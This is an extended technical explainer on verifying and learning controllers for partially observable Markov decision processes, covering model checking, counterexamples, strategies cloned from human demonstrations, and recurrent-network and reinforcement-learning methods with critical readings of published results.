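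For large chains, model checkers usually start with $x_t = 0$ outside the goal and apply the equations repeatedly until the values barely change. Stopping too early can give a badly wrong result. If an agent reaches the goal with probability one in ten million at every step and otherwise stays where it is, it will eventually get there with probability 1. But the first update raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0000001, and a program that checks only for small changes would stop there. Reliable methods also compute an upper bound and stop when it is close to the estimate. Heck and colleagues used such a method with a precision of 0.0001, so a result closer to the threshold than that would need a more exact calculation.

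### An example with one unknown

A robot stands in front of a crossing. If it goes forward, it reaches the other side with probability 0.9 and crashes with probability 0.1. If it waits, nothing happens with probability 0.98, and another vehicle hits it with probability 0.02. The robot has no memory and goes forward with probability $q$ at each step. Its probability $x$ of crossing safely satisfies

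$$x = 0.9\,q + 0.98\,(1-q)\,x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{0.9\,q}{0.02 + 0.98\,q}.$$

This gives 0.882 for $q = 0.5$ and 0.763 for $q = 0.1$. If the probability must be at least 0.85, the robot passes the check when it goes forward half the time but fails when $q = 0.1$. Solving the inequality for $q$ shows that every $q$ above 0.254 is sufficient.

The two robots could be clones of demonstrators who cross equally well, except that the second waits longer before crossing, with a 2% risk at each waiting step. Someone who watched a few runs might not notice the difference, but the equation includes every waiting step.

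### Counterexamples

When a controller violates the requirement, the checker can also show where it fails by giving a counterexample, which is a set of failing paths whose total probability is higher than the requirement allows. A path fails if it reaches a bad state or a state from which this controller can no longer reach the goal.

The hesitant robot crashes with probability 0.237, above the allowed 0.15. At each step from the crossing, it crashes while waiting with probability 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, crashes while going forward with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and stays at the crossing with probability 0.882. The probability of a crash within the first eight steps is 0.1504, which already exceeds 0.15, so the 16 paths to these crashes, two for each step, form a counterexample.

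The paths also show that this demonstrator has to wait less. Over the whole run, the robot crashes while waiting with probability 0.018/0.118 = 0.153, which exceeds the limit even without the crashes on the way across, so more practice at crossing would not be enough.

A counterexample that lists paths becomes long when a controller only just fails. If the requirement allowed a crash probability of 0.237, the list would need 108 paths of up to 54 steps. A set of critical states is a shorter counterexample. It is a part of the chain where failures are already too likely, even if every run that leaves it succeeds. In this example, the crossing and the crash state are enough.

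PAYNT can use critical states to discard many controllers at once. Suppose the robot must also choose one of four actions for each of ten other observations that do not occur at the crossing. Those choices cannot prevent the crashes, so all $4^{10}$ (about a million) controllers that behave the same way at the crossing fail.

### The upper bound from the underlying MDP

A program can also compute the best value of the underlying MDP in polynomial time, which shows how much room for improvement there is. The value $v_s$ of a state is 1 in the goal and 0 in a bad state, and otherwise

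$$v_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,v_{s'}.$$

If these equations have several solutions, the smallest non-negative one is correct. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, finds it.

At the crossing, the best choice is to go forward immediately, which has a value of 0.9, so no demonstrator can meet a requirement of 0.95. In the 6×6 room of Winterer and colleagues, the strategy from the game succeeds with probability 0.9933 and the upper bound is 0.9970, so a better strategy could gain at most 0.0037. In the 10×10 room, the success probability and the upper bound agree to four decimal places, so further search would be pointless.

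The bound is less useful when seeing the state would make a large difference. For the agent in front of two doors, the bound is 1, while the true value is ½. The belief grid in steps of $\frac13$ tightens the bound to ⅔, but grids can take exponential time and memory.

### What a passed or failed check proves

A passed check proves a probability of success for one controller in one model, so changing either requires a new check. For example, if an engineer extracts a controller from a neural network, the check applies to the controller, not the network, which may act differently after some histories.

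A failed check rules out only that controller. To show that no strategy is safe enough, one needs an upper bound below the threshold.

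## The 2018 experiment with human demonstrations

A fast check is of little use without a good candidate strategy. Carr and colleagues proposed getting one from a person playing a game, and presented the method at the American Control Conference in Milwaukee in June 2018. Jansen explained in the talk *Automation and Planning under Uncertainty and Partial Observability* (2019) that the researchers turn the planning problem into an arcade game, record how a human plays it, infer a strategy from the record and verify it. If the strategy fails verification, they put the human into the critical situations and collect more data.

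### The game and its player

The game takes place on a square grid with a goal, fixed obstacles and obstacles that move at random. The player moves an agent left, right, up or down, one cell at a time, until it reaches the goal or crashes.

The agent sees only the eight cells around it. Each cell contributes one bit, which is 1 if the cell contains an obstacle or lies outside the grid. This gives $2^8 = 256$ possible observations, which do not distinguish between walls, fixed obstacles and moving obstacles. The agent observes eight zeros anywhere in open space.

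The player sees the same eight cells and a map with the fixed obstacles and the goal. The map does not show where the agent is, so players first have to explore and compare what they see with the map. Once they are confident of the agent's position, they can head for the goal. Carr and colleagues considered it impractical to ask a person for a success probability of at least 90%, so they asked players to reach the goal safely and as quickly as possible.

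The size, obstacles, and start and goal positions of each grid are random. The researchers wanted a general strategy for a whole family of grids, which they could then apply to any particular one. They expected players who face a new goal each time to care more about avoiding obstacles than about speed.

The software keeps only the number of times the player chose action $a$ under observation $z$, which the paper calls $\Omega(z,a)$. Unlike the player, a clone built from these counts has no map, so it does not know where the goal is. The clone also has no memory. Suppose a moving obstacle has just disappeared from view on the right. A careful player remembers it and goes up, but goes right in other runs when there has been no obstacle nearby. The software records both decisions under the same observation, eight zeros. Even a clone with the player's exact frequencies will therefore sometimes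 go right when an obstacle is just out of sight. Carr and colleagues rely on random choices to make up for some of the missing memory, which works in some POMDPs but not in others.

### From counts to probabilities

The clone could choose each action as often as the player did after the same observation, but many observations are too rare for this. The researchers therefore pool similar ones. For example, going right to avoid an obstacle at the lower left is much the same as going left to avoid one at the upper right.

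Three numbers, called features, define what counts as similar. Let $L$, $R$, $T$ and $B$ be the number of ones in the left column, right column, top row and bottom row of the view, and write the action as a step $(a_x, a_y)$, so that "right" is $(1,0)$. The features are

$$f_1 = \text{number of ones}, \qquad f_2 = |a_x + R - L|, \qquad f_3 = |a_y + T - B| .$$

Both players in the example have the features 1, 0 and 1. Two pairs of observation and action are equivalent if all three features agree. Writing $F(z,a)$ for the set of pairs equivalent to $(z,a)$, the paper defines the strategy as

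$$\sigma(z,a) = \sum_{(z',a') \in F(z,a)} \frac{\Omega(z',a')}{\sum_{a''} \Omega(z',a'')} .$$

Each term is the frequency of one action under one observation. The sums for the four actions can add up to more than 1, so they are not yet probabilities. In open space, left and right have the same features, and so do up and down. Suppose the player made 100 decisions there and went right 40 times, up 40 times, left 10 times and down 10 times. The formula then gives every action the value 0.5, for a total of 2. Dividing by the total gives each action a probability of 0.25, which erases the player's strong preference for up and right.

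The same thing happens along a wall. If the goal is in the top right corner, a player at the right-hand wall goes up. But up and down have the same features there, so the clone chooses them equally often.

Dividing by the total also favours actions that have many equivalents. Suppose the player has one obstacle directly beside the agent and moves away from it with probability 0.6 and to each side with probability 0.2, whichever direction the obstacle is in. Moving away has four equivalent pairs and moving to a given side has eight, so the formula gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 for moving away and 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 for each side. After division by the total of 5.6, the clone moves away with probability 0.43. Averaging over the equivalent pairs instead of summing would have preserved the 0.6. The paper does not specify how the software normalises the strategy, so it is unclear how much this affected the experiments.

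If there are no data for an observation, the clone chooses each of the four actions with probability ¼, even if one of them leads into a visible obstacle. Carr and colleagues consider such cases rare and expect the later refinement to correct them. The clone in *Abstraction-Guided Policy Recovery from Expert Demonstrations* (Ponnambalam, Oliehoek and Spaan, 2021) also copies action frequencies, but in an unfamiliar state it tries to return to a familiar one, and it asks a human for help if it knows no way back. That agent sees the full state, though, and the method does not use a model checker.

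### How many decisions are enough

The researchers use Hoeffding's inequality to decide when to stop collecting data. It limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. For an error of at most $\varepsilon = 0.05$ with 99% confidence, so $\delta = 0.01$, the required number of decisions is

$$|\Omega| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2} \ln\frac{2}{\delta} \;=\; 200 \times 5.298 \;\approx\; 1{,}060 .$$

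They then assume that pooling makes each decision as useful as four, which reduces the number to 265. The factor of four is an estimate. They calculate that the gain is at most 70. For the observations most common in sparse grids, it ranges from 1 in open space, where there is no other observation to pool with, to 8 when a single cell contains an obstacle.

This calculation covers one frequency, such as how often the player goes right under one particular observation. The strategy has four frequencies for each of 256 observations. In a grid with one fixed and one moving obstacle, at most 117 of these observations can occur, but even then the player made, on average, little more than two decisions under each. If the player met an observation ten times, the inequality would guarantee only that the error is below 0.51, which is almost uninformative. To limit all the errors to 0.05 at once, with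 the same confidence and without pooling, the player would have to make 2,446 decisions under each observation, or about 626,000 in total.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the decisions are independent, but consecutive moves by the same player are not. Someone who is still exploring makes several exploratory moves in a row, and most people get better at a game as they play.

An error of 0.05 can also matter a great deal for safety. Suppose the player steps into a neighbouring obstacle with probability 0.01 and the clone with probability 0.06. The player then survives ten such encounters with probability 0.90, and the clone with probability 0.54. Imitation theory covers how such errors build up over a run. In the 2018 method, the safety guarantee comes entirely from the model checker, and the sample size only affects how good the first candidate is likely to be.

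### Sending the player back

For a particular grid, PRISM computes the probability that the general strategy arrives safely. If this probability is too low, the counterexample is a set of critical states, from which the strategy is comparatively unlikely to succeed. The game then starts in these states, and the player demonstrates what to do there.

Let $a^*$ be the player's choice under observation $z$, and let $x_z$ be the strategy's probability of success, averaged over all states that produce this observation. The software multiplies the probability of $a^*$ by $1/x_z$ and rescales all four probabilities so that they add up to 1:

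$$\sigma'(z,a^*) = \frac{1}{c} \cdot \frac{\sigma(z,a^*)}{x_z}, \qquad \sigma'(z,a) = \frac{1}{c}\,\sigma(z,a) \;\text{ for all other } a .$$

If all four actions have probability 0.25 and $x_z$ is 0.2, the player's choice gets five times its previous weight, and its probability rises to 0.625. A second correction with the same $x_z$ would raise it to 0.893. If $x_z$ is 0.8, the first correction raises the probability only to 0.294. The player's advice therefore changes the strategy most where the strategy is doing badly.

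Carr and colleagues call this a Bayesian update, although the factor $1/x_z$ is not a likelihood. The average $x_z$ weights all states with the same observation equally, even if the agent almost never visits some of them. If success is impossible from all of these states, the formula divides by zero. An action with probability zero stays at zero, so the player cannot introduce a move that the earlier data doesn't contain for any equivalent observation.

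The clone's lack of memory also limits the corrections. A new choice in one open cell changes the agent's behaviour in every open cell, including those where the old choice was better. A round of refinement is therefore not guaranteed to improve the strategy, but PRISM measures the effect after each round, so the researchers can keep the best version.

### Results on a 4×4 grid

The researchers built the game in MATLAB and tested refinement on 4×4 grids. In one test they measured only the probability of reaching the goal safely. In another they fixed the goal in the top right corner and also measured the expected cost, which is the average number of steps.

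| Rounds of refinement | Safe arrival, first test | Safe arrival, fixed goal | Expected cost, fixed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.129 | 0.225 | 13.57 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.503 | 9.11 |
| 2 | 0.721 | 0.592 | 7.15 |
| 3 | 0.799 | 0.610 | 6.06 |
| 4 | 0.799 | 0.636 | 5.92 |
| Bound or optimum | 1 | not given | 5 |

The general strategy failed in almost seven out of eight runs in the first test, which is unsurprising for an agent that does not know where the goal is. The first round of refinement brought the largest improvement, probably because the clone also learned which way to go from the player's corrections on a particular grid. The probability of success stopped rising after three rounds.

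These probabilities are exact for the clone on one small grid, but the paper does not report the player's own success rates. Without those rates, readers cannot tell how many of the remaining failures come from the player's mistakes and how many from the cloning.

None of the strategies for which Carr and colleagues report a probability would meet their example requirement of 90%. The underlying MDP gives an upper bound of 1, so it does not rule out a better strategy. A later experiment on a similar 4×4 task gives some indication of what is achievable. In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2019) obtained 0.82 with a memoryless strategy learned from computer-generated runs, while PRISM-POMDP, the belief-grid program, reached 0.93. The 0.799 from human demonstrations may therefore be close to the best this kind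 of clone can achieve, and much of the shortfall may be due to its lack of memory.

More than a third of the runs with this strategy never reach the goal, yet its expected cost of 5.92 steps is close to the optimum of 5. Under PRISM's usual definition, the expected cost of reaching a goal is infinite if some runs never reach it, so the researchers must have treated failed runs differently, but they do not explain how. If they counted a run that crashes early as a short run, a low expected cost does not necessarily mean that the strategy is good.

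The training grids also made a difference. Carr and colleagues trained strategies on different sets of grids with a fixed goal and tested them on a 4×4 grid without any refinement:

| Training grids | Safe arrival | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 4×4 only | 0.503 | 9.27 |
| Sizes from 4×4 to 11×11 | 0.425 | 10.59 |
| 10×10 only | 0.311 | 14.53 |

The optimal cost here was 3. Strategies from 10×10 grids transferred poorly, even though the agent's view is the same size on every grid, possibly because a player on a large grid makes many more decisions in open space and far fewer near walls. The differences could also be partly due to chance, since checking a strategy exactly removes chance from its evaluation but not from the demonstrations behind it. The paper mentions only "a human user" and gives no sign that anyone repeated the training, so a second player, or the same player on another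 day, might have produced different results.

### A comparison with automatic tools

The researchers tested how the method scales by comparing it with PRISM-POMDP and with point-based value iteration, which computes values only for a sample of beliefs. All the grids had one fixed and one moving obstacle, and the computer had 4 gigabytes of memory.

| Grid | States in the induced chain | Human demonstrations | PRISM-POMDP | Point-based value iteration |
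|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 277 | 44 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| 4×4 | 990 | 122 s | 5 s | 2,431 s |
| 5×5 | 2,459 | 175 s | 214 s | out of memory |
| 6×6 | 5,437 | 314 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| 10×10 | 44,794 | 1,668 s | out of memory | out of memory |
| 11×11 | not given | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

Carr and colleagues describe the improvement as "orders of magnitude". The largest model they solved has about 18 times as many states as the largest that PRISM-POMDP solved. On the two smallest grids, PRISM-POMDP was 20 and 26 times faster than the method that used human demonstrations.

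The three methods solve different problems. PRISM-POMDP looks for the best strategy of any kind and also computes an upper bound on what is possible. Point-based value iteration also approximates the best value but does not prove that a strategy meets a requirement. The human method produces one memoryless strategy and computes how good it is, which is a much easier task. Carr and colleagues could not make a closer comparison because no existing tool computed optimal randomised memoryless strategies.

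The comparison also lists times without probabilities of success. All the reported probabilities come from 4×4 grids, where PRISM-POMDP finishes in five seconds and human demonstrations are unnecessary. Only the human method finished on the 10×10 grid, and the paper does not report how safe that strategy was. Finishing does not show that the strategy was safe, because a strategy that moves at random would also have produced a chain that PRISM could check.

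It is also unclear what the times include. In the first refinement test, PRISM needed about 20 seconds in total to build and check the chains for all five versions of the strategy, but the comparison lists 122 seconds for a 4×4 grid. The paper does not specify whether the player's time accounts for the difference.

The failure at 11×11 was probably a limit of the prototype. PRISM-POMDP's model of that grid has 81,663 states, and model checkers can handle far larger Markov chains. In their 2019 study, Carr and colleagues applied the same general approach to a model with four million states, using a machine with three times as much memory.

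Winterer and colleagues had already handled 50×50 rooms in 2017 with their game abstraction, but only for an agent that always knows its own position, unlike the agent in the human experiment.

### Few successors with human players

Studies that combine human players, a hidden state and a model checker are hard to find after 2018. The authors had planned to study how to infer decisions that depend on memory and how to present counterexamples in a form people understand. They later studied memory, but without human players. In the 2019 study, a program generates the training data by solving the underlying MDP and sampling runs from the solution. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) also uses computer-generated data and mentions the human experiment only in a sentence on related work.

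Other groups have used similar loops with artificial demonstrators. In *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties*, Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia (2019) learn simple, verified robot controllers from a complex, unverified model-predictive controller, which repeatedly plans a short distance ahead. A verifier checks each candidate, and any counterexamples it finds are added to the training data.

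*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) gives an example of why such checks are necessary, in a model where the agent sees the full state. Its learner infers from demonstrations which states the expert values, rather than copying actions, and then computes a strategy that pursues those states. Zhou and Li gave it 10,000 demonstrations from a simulated expert on an 8×8 grid where one move in five goes in a random direction. None of the demonstrations entered an unsafe cell, but the learned strategy entered one within 64 steps with probability 82.6%. The learner had inferred where the goal was, but the demonstrations contained no evidence that the unsafe cells were worse than their neighbours.

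The expert's strategy enters an unsafe cell with probability 24.6%. Getting 10,000 safe demonstrations in a row by chance would be practically impossible, so they must have been selected from successful runs. Human experts may select in a similar way without meaning to, since people demonstrating a task usually show how to do it well. Zhou and Li therefore use counterexamples from the model checker as examples of failure. Their learner looks for a strategy that resembles the demonstrations and differs from the counterexamples. When they required a probability below 20%, it found a strategy with 19.0%, and when they required less than 5%, it found one with 4.2%. Both are safer than the expert's strategy. In the 2018 experiment, by contrast, a counterexample only determines where the human plays next, so any improvement depends on the human knowing what to do there.

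Robotics researchers have remained interested in learning from demonstrations, often without a model that a checker could use. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) conclude that demonstrations and reward functions have so far failed to make learned robot strategies trustworthy. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines a guarantee that needs no model, but it covers only whether a learned strategy performs as well as it can when it starts from suitable states. If the strategy's best success rate is 80%, the guarantee is also for 80%.

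The check requires a complete model of the task, and a program with such a model could replace the human by solving the underlying MDP and producing any number of demonstrations with almost no effort. But a program that sees the full state never has to find out where it is, so its demonstrations would not show how to explore. The human players in 2018 had to explore before they could head for the goal, and a robot with the same limited view needs to learn to do the same.

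## Experiments with recurrent networks trained on simulated runs

The 2018 clone had no memory and depended on a person willing to play. In 2019 Carr and colleagues replaced the person with a program that sees the full state, and the table of action counts with a recurrent neural network. A recurrent network carries a list of real numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. After each observation, it updates the hidden state and uses it to compute a probability for every action. The hidden state serves the same purpose as the memory nodes in a finite-state controller. But it can take infinitely many values, so the induced Markov chain may be infinite, and the researchers had to turn the network into a finite-state controller before they could check anything.

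### A demonstrator that sees the state

The program first solves the underlying MDP. It then simulates runs from states throughout the model, following the MDP strategy for a limited number of steps, and deletes the states from the record, leaving only observations and actions. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps, learns from these sequences to predict each action from all the observations and actions before it.

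A small example in the 2021 study by Carr and colleagues shows how memory helps. The agent lands at random in one of three states that all look blue, and the demonstrator reaches the goal from them with the actions "up, down", "down" and "up", respectively. These runs contain two ups and two downs under blue, so a memoryless clone chooses each action with probability ½ whenever it sees blue. A recurrent network goes up with probability ⅔ at the first step. If it has gone up and still sees blue, it always goes down, because the demonstrator did so in the only run where blue appeared again after an up.

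The researchers used about 1,500 samples for a 4×4 grid and about a million for a 20×20 grid. The networks correctly predicted 84% to 90% of the demonstrator's actions. More data would not remove all of the errors, because the demonstrator acts differently in states that the networks cannot distinguish.

### Hand-made memory and local improvements

In the 2019 version, the researchers designed the controller's memory update by hand instead of using the network's hidden state. For example, the controller moves to its next node whenever an observation repeats. They added the node to the network's observations, trained the network on this larger model, and recorded its action distribution for every pair of observation and node. These distributions fill the controller's action table, and a model checker computes the controller's probability of success.

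If the controller fails, the checker marks the critical states. For each observation $z$ under which an action may lead to a critical state, the program looks for better action probabilities:

$$\max_{\sigma(z,\cdot)}\;\min_{s:\,O(s)=z}\; p_s, \qquad p_s = \sum_a \sigma(z,a) \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,p^*(s') .$$

Here $p^*(s')$ is the probability of success from $s'$ under the current strategy. The program maximises the lowest probability of success among the states that look like $z$. We write this as a linear program by adding an unknown $t$, requiring $t \le p_s$ for each of these states, and maximising $t$.

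The two-cell corridor shows how such an improvement can go wrong. The memoryless clone of the demonstrator who watches from above turns with probability 9/19, and it succeeds with probability 0.5 from cell 1 and with certainty from cell 2. Suppose it turns with probability $x$ at the next step and then continues as before. It then succeeds with probability $0.95\,(1-x)$ from cell 1 and still with certainty from cell 2, so the solution of the linear program is $x = 0$. But a robot that never turns never reaches the goal. The calculated probabilities are correct only if the robot returns after one step to the old strategy, which does turn.

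Carr and colleagues point out that the improvement is only local, and they use the improved strategy only to generate new runs from the critical states. They then retrain the network on these runs, extract another controller and check it. They repeated this ten times for each model. On a 6×6 grid, the number of critical states fell as the probability of success rose.

The main task resembled the game of 2018:

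| Grid | Memory nodes | States | Safe arrival | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | none | 1,088 | 0.82 | 23 s |
| 4×4 | 2 | 13,373 | 0.91 | 47 s |
| 4×4 | 8 | 53,477 | 0.92 | 85 s |
| 10×10 | none | 49,060 | 0.79 | 14 min |
| 10×10 | 4 | 950,101 | 0.85 | 25 min |
| 10×10 | 8 | 1,900,197 | 0.81 | 30 min |
| 30×30 | none | 4,045,840 | 0.95 | 7 h |

On the 4×4 grid, PRISM-POMDP guaranteed 0.93 after 17 minutes, so giving the controller memory closed most of the gap. PRISM-POMDP ran out of computer memory on all grids of 5×5 and larger. On the 10×10 grid, eight nodes did worse than four, probably because the same amount of data must cover more combinations of observation and node. PRISM-POMDP also did better than the method on some small models. In a 4×4 delivery task on a slippery floor, the method's controller succeeded with probability 0.78 after 68 seconds, while PRISM-POMDP reached 0.90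 in 5 seconds.

For the 30×30 grid, the researchers trained the network on runs from a 10×10 grid, which works because the agent's view is the same size everywhere. The value of 0.95 is still exact for the large grid, up to the solver's precision, because the model checker analyses the large model and doesn't depend on where the training data came from. It is unclear how much better another strategy could be. The underlying MDP would give an upper bound, but the published table does not include one.

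### The rover that never inspects a rock

The method did worse on RockSample, a standard test problem in which a rover crosses a grid with several rocks. Drilling a good rock earns a reward, and drilling a bad one brings an equal penalty. The rover cannot see which rocks are good, but its "check" action gives a noisy reading of a chosen rock.

The demonstrator knows which rocks are good, so a check would use up a step without giving it new information. It never checks, so the network has no examples of checks to learn from. The recorded drilling doesn't help the rover either. If half of the rocks are good, the demonstrator drills half of them, and a clone that copies this proportion without knowing which rocks are good will lose as much on bad rocks as it gains on good ones. According to the 2021 study, the best memoryless controller on the largest RockSample model drills no rocks and drives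 straight to the exit for a reward of 10.

Retraining does not fix this. The new runs start in critical states, but they come from the same kind of demonstrator. As long as the current strategy does not depend on the reading, a check does not change the rover's prospects, so nothing in the linear program favors a check.

| Grid and rocks | Point-based solver | Hand-made memory | Extracted memory |
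|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, 4 rocks | 18.04 | 17.71 | 16.11 |
| 5×5, 5 rocks | 19.23 | 18.40 | 15.00 |
| 7×7, 8 rocks | 21.46 | 20.32 | 19.53 |

Carr and colleagues obtained these rewards by forcing the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time, an approach they call far from optimal. The table therefore shows how well the method does when someone who already knows that checking matters adds it by hand. On a less familiar task, the model checker would return a low value without showing that the data lacks a useful action.

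### Turning the hidden state into memory nodes

Hand-made memory also worked badly on mazes and empty grids. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) therefore extracts the memory from the network itself. It uses quantised bottleneck insertion, a technique by Koul, Fern and Greydanus. A small additional network compresses the hidden state into $B$ numbers, rounds each to −1, 0 or 1, and passes the result to the layer that chooses the action. With $B = 3$, there are only $3^3 = 27$ possible memory values.

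The program then runs the modified network in the simulator and records each transition between values, along with the action and observation that led to it. Every value that occurs becomes a memory node. The number of nodes is usually much smaller than $3^B$, because most combinations never occur.

| Task | Hand-made memory | Extracted memory | Best solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with 7 rows | 14.40 steps (6 nodes) | 13.29 steps (3 nodes) | 12.04 steps |
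| Maze with 12 rows | 100.21 steps (11 nodes) | 23.02 steps (5 nodes) | out of memory |
| Empty 5×5 grid | 6.62 steps (4 nodes) | 5.91 steps (9 nodes) | 5.42 steps |
| Empty 25×25 grid | 531.05 steps (24 nodes) | 35.32 steps (16 nodes) | out of memory |
| 5×5 grid with obstacles | 0.92 (8 nodes) | 0.95 (8 nodes) | out of memory |

The extracted controllers are clearly better, but the paper's claim that they come within 2% of the optimum holds only for some of the smallest models. On the seven-row maze, the controller needs 10% more steps than the best solver's strategy.

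The learned controllers can also be needlessly complicated, as on the empty grid. The agent starts in a random cell and has to find the top right corner, but sees nothing until it gets there. A two-node controller that alternates between moving right and moving up takes 5.42 steps on average on the 5×5 grid, which is optimal, and 31.9 on the 25×25 grid. On the 25×25 grid, the network's controller has eight times as many nodes and takes 11% more steps.

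If an extracted controller fails the check, the program either allows more memory nodes or trains the network on more runs. The choice depends on the average entropy of the controller's choices in the critical states, scaled from 0 (always the same action) to 1 (uniformly random). If the average is above 0.5, the program assumes that the network has not learned which action to take and generates more runs. Otherwise it adds memory. In the example with the three blue states, a controller that always goes up reaches the goal with probability only ⅓. Its entropy is 0, so the program adds a second node, and a controller that alternates between up and down then meets the requirement of 0.9.

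In most of the experiments, the entropy fell as the amount of data grew. But the test can be misleading when a choice is random for a good reason. In the same example, the network chooses up first in two of three cases, which gives an entropy of 0.92. More runs of the same kind would not change this, because the demonstrator observes which of the three states it is in and the network doesn't.

In their 2021 study, Carr and colleagues extended the method to tasks with several stages, such as going back and forth between two places forever. For these tasks, the network needs memory both to estimate the agent's position and to track its progress on the task. They translated the task into an automaton and added the automaton's state to the model, so that the training runs also reflected this progress. On the slippery 4×4 floor, this raised the probability of success from 0.80 to 0.85.

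For a 5×5 grid with obstacles, the whole procedure took 312 seconds, of which training took 66% and model checking 0.7%. On larger grids, extraction and checking take a larger share of the time, and the 40×40 grid exceeded the 28-hour limit mainly because the program took too long to build and check the Markov chain. Extra memory stopped helping at around six to eight nodes. For the 10×10 grid, the 2020 paper lists a success probability of 0.90 and the 2021 paper 0.85, with identical running times, and it is unclear why the probabilities differ.

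### A network that learns by trial and error

Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) train the network without a privileged demonstrator in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their program LEXPOP uses reinforcement learning, in which the network acts in a simulator, receives a reward for good results, and adjusts its parameters to make successful actions more likely. Because the network gets only the observations, it can learn that an action such as checking a rock leads to better results later, and the controller cloned from it has the same information as its demonstrator.

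Rewards are rare in the test models, so Hudák and colleagues give the network 40 points for reaching the goal during training. They don't penalize failure, because penalties usually made the networks too cautious. They also discount later rewards by a factor of 0.995 per step, because training was unstable without discounting. A goal 100 steps away therefore counts for only 61% of its value. Some actions are illegal in many states. If the network chooses one, the simulator replaces it with a random legal action, and the network gets no signal that this happened.

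As a result, the network learns a slightly different task from the one specified. This may reduce performance, but it does not weaken the final check, because Storm evaluates the controller using the original model and requirement.

The researchers also tried to train a network with a small discrete memory directly, which would have made the cloning step unnecessary. It explored the model poorly and learned much more slowly than the ordinary recurrent network. They therefore kept the ordinary network for learning and recorded about a million steps of its behaviour for cloning.

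### Two methods of cloning

The first cloning method is Alergia, an algorithm that learns automata from recorded sequences. It arranges the runs in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges pairs of nodes if what follows them is statistically similar. The merged nodes become the controller's memory nodes, and the recorded frequencies become its action probabilities.

For example, a robot in the two-cell corridor might always go forward three times and then turn. Its next action is the same after no moves as after one, but the turn is three moves away in the first case and two in the second. Alergia therefore keeps these nodes separate and finds a controller with four nodes. If the robot instead turns with probability 0.01 at every step, the future looks the same from every node, so only one node remains.

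If a finite controller produced the recorded behaviour, Alergia recovers it exactly given enough data. However, a network with a continuous hidden state may not correspond to any finite controller. When a history occurs only a few times in the data, there is also little evidence that its futures differ from those of other histories, so the algorithm may merge a rare dangerous situation with a common harmless one.

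The second method trains another network to predict the first network's actions. Hudák and colleagues call it a self-interpretable Gumbel softmax network, or SIG. Its memory has to pass through a layer with one entry for each memory node. At each step the network computes a score $p_i$ for every node $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next node. Picking one node at random would interrupt training, because a jump from one node to another has no gradient. During training the network therefore uses a blend of nodes,

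$$y = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{p+g}{\tau}\right),$$

where $g$ is random noise from the Gumbel distribution and $\tau$ is a number called the temperature. If the scores plus noise are 2, 1 and 0, the weights at $\tau = 1$ are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $\tau = 0.1$ the first node has more than 99.99% of the weight. The program lowers the temperature over the course of training, so the blend gradually turns into a choice of one node, with the same probabilities as the softmax of the original scores.

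To build the controller, the program feeds every combination of node and observation into the trained network and records the outputs in a table. The user sets the maximum number of nodes directly, whereas with the quantised bottleneck the number of possible nodes grows exponentially with $B$. The table also includes outputs for combinations that never occurred in the recorded runs. These outputs are guesses, but Storm checks them as part of the controller.

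### LEXPOP against SAYNT

Hudák and colleagues compared LEXPOP with SAYNT, which combines belief exploration with a search for small controllers. Both had about half an hour per model, and LEXPOP spent 23 minutes of it on training and 2 to 8 minutes on cloning. The LEXPOP results below are averages over ten runs, excluding the most extreme ones. Higher values are better, and the last three rows are probabilities of success.

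| Model | States | SAYNT | Network (sampled) | Alergia controller | SIG controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 | −7.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
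| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

LEXPOP clearly outperformed SAYNT on the five largest models, where SAYNT had to explore too many beliefs and relied mostly on the memoryless strategy it started with. The learned controllers are small, with three nodes for SIG and 4 to 20 for Alergia, so strategies for these models apparently require little memory.

SAYNT did much better on rocks-16. The network's sampled value is already far below SAYNT's result, and the SIG controller's value is only another 0.53 lower, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from training rather than cloning. On maze-10, the network did better than SAYNT, but cloning removed that advantage.

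Hudák and colleagues did not compare LEXPOP directly with the earlier method that extracted controllers from recurrent networks, because they could not get that method to run. They also extended LEXPOP to families of models, where cloning proved harder.

A user with ten times the computing time could do better than these averages by training ten networks and keeping the best controller. This choice is more reliable when the model checker computes each controller's value without sampling. With sampled values, the controller that scored highest might only have been lucky in its simulations.

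### Whose certificate it is

In the drone model, the networks' average success probability is 0.61, estimated from simulations, and their controllers' is 0.58, computed by solving equations for each controller's induced Markov chain. Each network was usually simulated more than 2,000 times, and a run that took more than 600 steps counted as a failure. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,000 independent runs determine a success probability to within 0.036 with 99% confidence. Getting within 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 26,500 runs.

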